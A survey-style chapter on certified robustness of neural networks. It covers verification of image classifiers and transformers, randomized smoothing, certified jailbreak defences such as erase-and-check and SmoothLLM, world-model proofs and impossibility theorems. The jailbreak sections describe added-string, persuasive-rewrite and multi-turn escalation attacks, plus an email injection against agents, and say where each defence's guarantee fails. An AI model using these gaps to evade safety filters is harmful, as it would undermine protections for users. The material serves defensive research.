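CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. When the limit on changes to a picture rises from 2/255 to 8/255, which is still small, ordinary accuracy falls by 26 percentage points and certified accuracy falls by 31.

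The wide network's lower certified accuracy doesn't show that it is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. Its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network. The unfinished images alone took about 17 days of computing.

This uncertainty is one reason why certified robustness is usually lower than tested robustness. Testing tends to overestimate robustness because it counts an image as safe whenever the attacks fail, while verification tends to underestimate it because it counts only images that it can prove safe. The true figure lies in between, and closing the gap takes stronger attacks, tighter limits or more computing time.

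### Why transformers are harder

Large language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition are tiny by comparison, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these tasks and removed images that a strong attack could fool or a simple verifier could verify. Nobody found a counterexample for the remaining 200 images, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of them robust within 100 seconds each.

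Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks. The proofs may be correct, but this result can't confirm that, because a program that always answered "robust" would have got the same score. On other tasks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each word to the others. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the graph of their product is a curved saddle, and the verifier has to bound it from above with a flat surface. The surface $q - k + 1$ is never below the product, but at $q$ = 1 and $k$ = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. The surface $k - q + 1$ is exact at that corner but equally far off at the opposite one. Taking the lower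 of the two surfaces at each point would be more accurate, but the resulting bound has more than one flat piece, and the number of pieces grows exponentially from layer to layer.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, compromise by writing the bent surface as a formula containing a ReLU, then applying the sloping lines that verifiers already use for ReLU neurons. They tested this on ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. In most of 1,400 tasks it gave more precise results than the best earlier method, though it was somewhat slower. They still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

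The largest attempt so far used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first verification of a 124-million-parameter language model from input to output. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the certificates cover small changes to those numbers. The changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

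Zhang and colleagues' certificates are not complete proofs, because the method estimates the approximation error in the deeper layers from samples and doubles it for safety. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, whereas attacks and random sampling suggested that up to 90.9% might be robust. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

### Proof by majority vote

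Randomized smoothing avoids these difficulties because it doesn't analyze the network's internals. It only takes a vote among the labels that the network gives to noisy copies of an image. The noise follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is the typical change to each pixel value. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) how large an attack can be without changing the result of the vote.

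Suppose the network labels a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$. The argument has three steps.

1. The worst case is a network that labels everything on one side of a flat boundary "cat" and everything on the other side "dog", with the attacker heading straight for the boundary. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other network with the same $p$ can lose votes faster.
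2. In this worst case, only noise towards or away from the boundary matters. For a fraction $p$ of the copies to land on the cat side, the image must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the boundary. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies. It is 1.28 for 90%.
3. "Cat" keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, so the certified radius is

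$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof holds for a network of any size or design. But it covers only the vote, so an operator who deploys the original network without the noise gets no guarantee.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from samples. Suppose it takes $n = 100{,}000$ samples, allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false certificate, and the network labels every noisy copy "cat". By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ rule, the share of other answers is at most about $6.9/n$, or 0.007%. That share of a bell curve lies more than 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so no image can get a radius above $3.8\sigma$ with these settings. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about $4.3\sigma$.

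A certificate with 100,000 samples takes 100,000 runs of the network, or 100 seconds per image on a computer that can classify 1,000 images a second. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, a developer who certifies 10,000 images should also expect up to ten false certificates.

### Noise against accuracy

A larger $\sigma$ gives a larger radius for the same $p$ but makes images harder to recognise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists the certified accuracy of Cohen's networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

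| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros follow from the cap, because with $\sigma$ = 0.25 no certified radius can exceed 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95, however robust the network is. The developer has to choose $\sigma$ in advance, and no setting is best at every radius.

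Better networks have improved these numbers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at radius 0.5 in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), compared with 49% for Cohen's networks. They used a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Neither network needed special training, but each certificate takes more computation because every copy has to pass through both.

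*Robust and Accurate* (2022) reduces the loss of accuracy by combining two networks. A selection rule chooses, for each image, between an accurate network that offers no certificates and a smoothed network that does. Using only the accurate network gives 83.4% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. At the other extreme, the system classifies 59.8% of images correctly and certifies 45.8% at radius 0.5. An intermediate setting raises ordinary accuracy to 74.2% and lowers certified accuracy to 40.2%.

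The size of the image causes a problem that is harder to fix. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is 388. An attacker who may move the picture by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 can change one number by half its full range. But if he changes all the numbers equally, he can change each by only 0.5/388, or 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The panda attack changed every number by 0.007, so a certificate that covers it needs a radius of about 2.7. Cohen's networks had a certified accuracy of only 12% to 15% at radii of that size.

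Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that a different kind of noise won't solve this. For a broad class of noise distributions, the certifiable change per pixel shrinks at least as fast as one divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Doubling a picture's width and height therefore at least halves the certifiable change. Larger pictures can often tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and this offsets part of the loss.

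### Which systems can carry useful certificates

The best-known verified networks belong to ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. One property checked is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

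When researchers first checked these networks, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, despite the enormous number of on-off combinations that 300 neurons allow. In 47 of the tasks, the tools found that the network breaks the property, which is also useful because it gives engineers a specific situation in which the network fails.

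These certificates are more meaningful than most image certificates because each input is a physical quantity. A range of distances, angles and speeds covers situations that aircraft can really be in, including very different ones. An image certificate usually covers only slight noise added to one photograph, and few real attackers would limit themselves to that.

Even a physically meaningful threat model can be too narrow to be useful. In another group of competition tasks, networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves, as it would on a robot. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

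Small controllers can sometimes be verified over every input they might encounter, not just near particular examples. One set of tasks tests networks meant to show that a controlled machine will always stay within safe limits. Because at most six numbers describe the machine's state, α,β-CROWN could check every state in the allowed range. It proved six of the 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six. The drone tasks in the table are similar, but replace the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it. If the imitation is poor, the real drone could become unstable despite a proof.

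A useful certificate requires that a short list of numbers can describe the situations that matter, that the verifier can determine whether nearly all neurons are on or off across those situations, and that someone can state precisely what the network must do in them. Small controllers often meet these conditions. A large language model answering open-ended requests meets none of them, and randomized smoothing doesn't remove the difficulty, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can.

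## Do the certificates for language models cover harmful requests?

AI companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about how to build a bomb. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Since 2023, researchers have published several defences with guarantees against jailbreaks. Most of these guarantees hold only up to a certain edit distance, meaning the number of characters or tokens the attacker adds, removes or changes.

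Edit distance plays the same role for text as the pixel limit does for images, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing one word turns "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" into the opposite question, "Which mushrooms are deadly to eat?" Yet "How do I pick locks?" and "What's the best way of opening a door without its key?" ask much the same thing and have no words in common. Prompts also vary in length. An attacker can add ten pages to a one-line request, and adding one word at the start shifts every later word.

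### Erase-and-check

Many jailbreaks add text to a harmful request without changing the request itself, such as a string of random-looking words that an automated search has found to work. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, a defence that undoes such additions. A safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

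If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter classifies the original as harmful, the system rejects the attacked version. The proof holds for any added tokens, however the attacker found them.

The system therefore catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches without an attack. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A much smaller model, DistilBERT, caught all 120 of its test prompts after training for the task, though by the $3/n$ rule it could still miss up to 2.5% of similar ones. On its own, without the certified system, the DistilBERT filter detected no harmful prompts after an automated attack added just 12 tokens.

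The number of versions of a prompt that the filter has to check depends on where the added tokens may be. The counts below are for a 30-token prompt with up to six added tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

In the scattered case, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six tokens. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these have no certificate.

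Every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. The certificate doesn't limit such errors, so a filter that called everything harmful would have a perfect certificate but be useless. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured how often their system accepted harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, it accepted about 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

### Voting over altered copies

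*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. Another program, the judge, marks each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict. This works because random-looking attack strings are fragile. In tests on two models, changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

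Suppose there are 11 copies and each resists the attack with probability 0.8. The probability that at least six resist is

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11} \binom{11}{t}\, 0.8^{t}\, 0.2^{11-t} \approx 0.99.$$

If each copy resists with probability 0.4, the majority resists with probability 0.25, because the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. Assuming independence is reasonable here, unlike in the argument for backup software, because the defender draws the random changes separately for each copy, but the 0.8 figure is doubtful.

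SmoothLLM's certificate derives this number from the assumption that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the attacker's string have changed. A typical attack on Llama 2 in the paper had 168 characters, including the attacker's string of 95. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If $k$ is 8, a copy resists with probability 0.78, and a majority of 11 copies resists about 98% of the time. If $k$ is 12, a copy resists with probability 0.09, and a majority almost never does.

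Unlike the smoothing theorem for images, which holds for any network and any attack within the radius, SmoothLLM's certificate holds only for attacks with a known $k$. Nobody can know $k$ for an attack that doesn't exist yet, and Robey and colleagues themselves call the assumption "simplifying".

It also turned out to be false for the attacks that Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested on Llama 2 and another small model, Vicuna. The success rate fell steadily as more characters changed but didn't drop to zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

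$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3% however many characters change. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed. An organisation that accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 5% can read off the curve that $k$ should be 6. In their example of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string, each copy then resists with probability of at least 0.93. By their formula, a vote among ten copies would resist more than 99.99% of the time.

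This figure is too optimistic, because the curve averages over many attack strings, while the proof holds only if each string stays within the 5% limit. An average of 5% could mean that every string works on 5% of its altered copies, in which case the vote defeats them all. It could also mean that 5% of the strings work on nearly every copy, and the vote can't stop those. An attacker would reuse the strings that work. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also caution that they studied only 7-billion-parameter models and that their curves may not apply to other attacks.

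### A proof that doesn't support its certificates

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Certified Semantic Smoothing, a defence that hides tokens instead of changing characters. It makes several copies of the conversation, each containing the fixed parts and a random selection of the user's tokens. A version of Llama 3 trained to handle the missing tokens decides whether to refuse each copy, and the defence follows the majority decision.

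Suppose the user's text has $n$ tokens, the attacker has replaced $r$ of them, and each copy keeps $m$. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}.$$

Such a copy is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so the attacker can't affect its vote. The attacker can change at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of the votes. Each vote switched from refusal to compliance cuts refusal's lead by two votes, so refusal is sure to win if its original lead was more than $2(1-\rho)$ of the votes.

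This argument is sound and, unlike SmoothLLM's, needs no assumptions about the attack. But the paper's theorem and certification procedure require a lead of only $1-2\rho$, exactly one less than the argument requires, and the proof doesn't support this lower threshold. A lead of that size guarantees only that some copies will still refuse after the attack, not that most will.

At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token gives $\rho$ = 0.3. The proof then requires a lead of 1.4, but even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so the proof can't certify even one replaced token. The paper nevertheless reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack. With the paper's 100,000 copies per prompt, even the weaker condition could certify at most seven replaced tokens.

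If each copy keeps only 10% of the tokens, the proof can cover up to six replaced tokens, provided nearly all the copies agree. But the model then scores 34.2% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, compared with 67.9% when copies keep 70%. Because the proof compares prompts position by position, it doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens, although the paper describes an attacker who can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them.

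The measured results don't depend on the proof. In tests on Llama 3 against one known automated attack, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. Reported accuracy on harmless prompts fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%, but it isn't clear what these two figures measure, because the paper describes them as MMLU scores but gives the MMLU score at this setting as 67.9%.

### What an edit limit leaves out

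Random changes to characters also damage ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore proposes voting over copies altered without changing their meaning. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its system garbles each copy, then repairs it by a method such as spell-checking, paraphrasing or summarising before the model answers.

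The guarantee in the title concerns only the vote. If each of $N$ copies leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, at least half of them do so with probability $1-\epsilon$ or more whenever

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}.$$

For 11 copies and a 99% guarantee, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.96, although exact arithmetic shows that 0.81 is enough. The theorem doesn't show that $\alpha$ is this high for any particular attack. Lin and colleagues also assume that $\alpha$ rises at a minimum rate as the system garbles more of the prompt. They call this a Lipschitz condition, but that kind of condition limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises.

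Their experiments, which are more informative, tested several defences on Vicuna against three kinds of attack. One adds a random-looking string to the request, another uses a language model to rewrite the request persuasively, and the third combines different jailbreak strategies. The last column shows how often the model followed harmless instructions correctly.

| Defence | Added string succeeds | Persuasive version succeeds | Combined strategies succeed | Instructions followed |
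|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Every defence nearly eliminated the attack that adds a string, which is the kind that edit limits describe, but each stopped the combined strategies less than two-thirds of the time. Disrupt-and-rectify hardly reduced the model's usefulness, but it took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds with one copy. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM roughly halved the share of instructions that the model followed, so the small losses that Kumar and colleagues measured on harmless prompts may not be typical.

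Erase-and-check offers no guarantee against a rephrased request because its proof only covers prompts that contain the original request. Kumar and colleagues suggest future work on certificates that allow changes to the request itself. The certificate also doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses. If the Llama 2 filter misses 8% of harmful prompts, an attacker can send those unchanged.

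Voting systems have similar problems because their certificates are about answers that a particular program, the judge, labels harmful. Robey and colleagues found that the model often replied to heavily garbled prompts by saying that the question made no sense, and some judges counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

### Certificates over meaning

A guarantee against rephrasing would have to cover every text with the same meaning, so it needs a definition of "same meaning". Researchers have so far used narrow substitutes for such a definition. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a model's output against the replacement of words with synonyms, which it takes from a dictionary database and a measure of word similarity. It first deletes words that seem irrelevant and computes the certified radius for the remaining text, so the guarantee depends on how well it chooses the words to delete.

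*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies that the numbers a program uses to represent a text stay nearly the same under every edit on a fixed list, which includes synonyms and switches between active and passive sentences. The paper states that this property is not about the text's meaning. An auditor can add another paraphrase to the list, which can only weaken the guarantee or leave it unchanged.

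Another option is to use a language model to judge what counts as a paraphrase. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this to test guard models, which score answers for safety, and to train them to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. This addresses the filter's errors directly, but it provides no certificate, and the language model can also misjudge paraphrases.

### Long conversations and agents

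An attacker can also spread a request over several harmless-looking messages. If every message has a 95% chance of leaving the conversation safe, the guarantee for ten messages is only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, improve this guarantee by grouping similar conversations and separately bounding the risk of staying within a group and the risk of moving to another.

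| Model | Messages | Certified chance of staying safe | Measured, under gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 58% |

A 32% chance of staying safe is far too low to justify deploying anything dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that the formal guarantee covers only attackers who edit at most five characters of each message. It therefore doesn't apply to the gradual escalation in the last column. And the theorem needs the worst case over all conversations in a group, but the researchers estimated it from 100 samples per group, which can easily miss it.

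Agents that use tools are even harder to cover. An agent may read emails and web pages that an attacker wrote, and these can be far longer than any certified number of added tokens. The attacker's text also may not contain a harmful request. For instance, an email that redirects an invoice payment may use the same words as a genuine instruction from the user. A filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the two, so a certificate built on that filter doesn't protect against such an email.

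### Certificates over distributions of prompts

*Lumos* (2025) describes another approach, which bounds how often a model fails on prompts from a stated source instead of covering every input. Testers draw prompts independently from the source, count the safe answers, and calculate a range that contains the true rate of safe answers with, for example, 95% confidence. The source can include rephrased requests and any other attack the testers can generate, so this kind of certificate can cover attacks that fall outside edit limits.

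*BEAVER* (2025) applies the idea to requests, each combined with 100 to 200 adversarial contexts. It computes a proven bound for each of 300 sampled prompts per task, then generalises from them statistically. By the $3/n$ rule, even 300 prompts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers to calculate a minimum for the chance that it gives one. Ordinary sampling usually gives a minimum of zero because well-trained models so rarely give harmful answers. A higher minimum can prove that a model is unsafe, but this is less useful than a low maximum, which is needed to show that a model is safe.

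An attacker doesn't draw prompts from the source that testers sampled. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a guarantee for programs that judge other models' answers, over a source of prompts that may include jailbreaks and long conversations. If the prompts or the model answering them change, developers have to recompute the guarantee from a new labelled sample. A new type of jailbreak changes the prompts, and developers may not notice it until the attack has succeeded.

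GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable models with certificates in any of these papers, both date from 2024. The model's age hardly matters for erase-and-check, because the certificate concerns only the filter. A company could put this filter in front of its newest model, where companies now rely on uncertified classifiers. The system would then be certain to catch any request that the filter already recognises as harmful, even with a short addition of the covered kind, but it would have no guarantee of catching the same request reworded.

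## Can safety in the real world be specified and proved?

The certificates discussed so far concern what a network outputs. A verifier can prove that a steering controller never gives a command above 0.6, but whether the car stays on the road also depends on the tyres, the weather and the other drivers. A proof that the car is safe therefore needs a mathematical description of the car and its surroundings. In the Guaranteed Safe AI scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, this description is the world model, and the verifier uses it to show that the system meets a safety specification.

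### A power grid as an example

Suppose a controller has to keep the frequency of a power grid close to 50 Hz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Let $x$ be the current deviation in Hz, and let $y$ be the deviation the grid would eventually reach if the present imbalance lasted. A very simple world model, invented for this example, is

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + y_t}{2}, \qquad y_{t+1} = \frac{y_t}{2} + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 0.1.$$

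Each second, the frequency moves halfway towards $y$ and the controller halves the imbalance. Meanwhile, customers switching things on and off add a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.1 in either direction. The safety specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.5 Hz.

Checking that the grid is within the limit now doesn't prove that it will stay there. If $x$ is 0.4 and $y$ is 1, the grid meets the specification, but a second later the deviation is 0.7. Simulations can't prove it either, because nobody can run every sequence of disturbances forever.

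A proof is possible with the right auxiliary quantity, which engineers call a barrier function. Let $V$ be the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$, and suppose $V$ is at most 0.5. The next $x$ is the average of two numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so it is also in that range. The next $|y|$ is at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. $V$ is therefore still at most 0.5, and the same argument applies to every later second. If the grid starts with $V$ at or below 0.5, it never breaks the limit.

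The model allows any disturbance within a range, instead of predicting when people will put the kettle on, and the proof has to hold for every disturbance in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A controller told to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz gains nothing by making it even steadier, whereas one told to make it "as steady as possible" could always push further.

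The same three components are much harder to build for a general-purpose chatbot.

| Component | Grid controller | Chatbot that must never give harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Frequency, imbalance and the range of disturbances | What users know, what they want and what they will do with the advice |
| Safety specification | Deviation of at most 0.5 Hz | A definition of harm that covers disputed cases |
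| Verifier | Barrier function and a check of one step | No known method |

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties such as the 0.5 Hz limit, is routine in engineering.

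### What a neural certificate proves

A real grid has thousands of changing quantities, and its controller might be a neural network, so nobody could find a suitable $V$ by hand. A neural certificate is a $V$ that is a trained network.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the appeal of this approach. As with proofs, AI can do the hard work of finding a certificate while people trust only a small checker. For a barrier function, the procedure goes roughly like this:

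1. Train a network to give low values to permitted starting states and high values to forbidden states.
2. Ask a verifier to prove that no step allowed by the world model can carry the system from a low value to a high one.
3. If the verifier finds a state where this fails, add it to the training data and start again.

Only the check in step 2 matters, regardless of how the network arrived at $V$ or how well it was trained.

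Other certificates prove other things. A Lyapunov function falls at every step until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction, and so proves that the system settles down. If the disturbances are random, a certificate can bound a probability. Suppose $V$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Then

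$$P(\text{the system ever enters a forbidden state}) \le V(\text{starting state}).$$

A starting value of 0.001 limits the risk to 0.1% for as long as the system runs.

The check in step 2 is a network verification problem. Tools in the 2026 competition solved such problems for machines described by at most six numbers, but larger systems are harder to verify. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current methods for learning certificates need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need to know the system's full dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

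An accurate model matters because the proof applies only to the model. The barrier function for the grid would still work even if disturbances reached 0.25. But suppose a power station fails and causes a disturbance of 0.6 when $x$ and $y$ are both 0.5. Two seconds later the deviation is 0.675. The proof is still valid, but only for a grid where disturbances this large can't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so with one-second steps, 99% confidence in the grid for a year requires $\epsilon$ to be about one in three billion. By the $3/n$ rule, establishing that from observation alone would take about 300 years without a model error. The proof removes the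 need to test the controller this thoroughly, but someone still has to justify the same level of confidence in the model. That is easier than testing the controller if the model follows from well-tested physics, but not if it is a guess about how customers behave.

Engineers can also add a monitor that compares events with the world model. Ammann describes systems that combine such a monitor with a main controller and a backup controller. On the grid, the monitor would detect a disturbance above 0.25 and switch to a backup that disconnects some customers. This helps only if the backup can still bring the grid under control, which also depends on a model. Delgrange has a similar idea for a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has no data on the forklifts that use it. A good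 verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

### Physics, cells and missing data

The power grid is an easy case because engineers already have good equations for it. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone has adequate equations for the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered viruses and mass manipulation.

Hatfield-Dodds's view is that biologists are very far from being able to prove a DNA sequence harmless, and the current limits of cell simulation support it. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a bacterium stripped down to a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a new virus might do its damage over years.

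Defenders reply that physicists already know the laws behind everything that happens on Earth under ordinary conditions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version of this argument, the best current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain limits, so a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. Critics answer that knowing the laws is different from being able to calculate with them. Engineers who work with friction or turbulence rely on approximations fitted to experiments, and choose different ones for different problems.

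The defenders can partly answer this objection, because a proof needn't simulate anything. The energy of a frictionless spring never changes, so we can, without calculating its path, put a limit on how far it will ever stretch. The barrier function for the grid works the same way. But engineers design grids and springs so that such quantities exist, and nobody has found one for the immune system.

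Missing data is a separate problem, because even a perfect model requires data about the initial state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer these facts from observations and to allow generously for uncertainty. Rough measurements are enough for the grid, because its certificate covers every starting state with $V$ at or below 0.5. But for toxicity, a range wide enough to cover what biologists don't know might include both harmless and deadly outcomes, which would make a proof impossible.

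Even in software, where models can be exact, some properties are much harder to prove than others. Proving that a server never reveals its password requires a model of that server, but proving that an AI agent's harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in another company's billing system requires a model of every system the agent might contact. Proofs are therefore better suited to protecting a particular system from AI than to showing that an AI agent will do no harm anywhere.

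The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Critics argue that a drone that provably couldn't crash would be very valuable, so the lack of one suggests that such proofs are out of reach. Defenders reply that engineers have rarely designed physical systems to be provable, and that AI is making proofs both more necessary and easier to produce. AI is making proofs easier to produce for software, but that doesn't resolve the objection about the models of the physical world that safety proofs rely on.

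Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps, for instance, when an auditor wants to know what could go wrong. But a proof leaves out the effects that nobody thought to model, which a test on the real grid includes. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, whereas the verifier needs one that covers every plan. The AI's own model might also be as hard to understand as the rest of the network.

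### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several papers make the stronger claim that no progress in modelling or computing could ever provide such guarantees. Two of them build on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never outputs a harmful command". No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

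No perfect safety checker can exist, because it could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. To find out whether some program $Q$ ever stops, one could write a second program that first runs $Q$ in isolation and then outputs a harmful command. The second program is unsafe if and only if $Q$ stops, so the checker's result would settle the question.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every program, but it doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Suppose an AI system of any complexity proposes commands for the grid, and a short final step replaces every command above 0.5 with 0.5. No command above 0.5 can reach the grid, and the proof only has to cover the final step. Developers can also use a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer, and redesign a system until the checker succeeds. But if they build a system without regard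 to proof, they can't count on getting an answer.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, exhaustive search would in principle find the answer.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) claims that a procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time (polynomial in the system's size).

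One theorem in the paper combines Rice's theorem with the NP-completeness of network verification, and it is sound for the hardest cases. Agarwal notes that the undecidability part doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

The other theorem is weaker than it looks. The argument is that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so some aligned system and some misaligned one will give the same answers to all of them. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a verifier can also read the system's parameters. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for every input above a threshold $\theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a verifier can do so by reading $\theta$ or by trying the input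 0.05.

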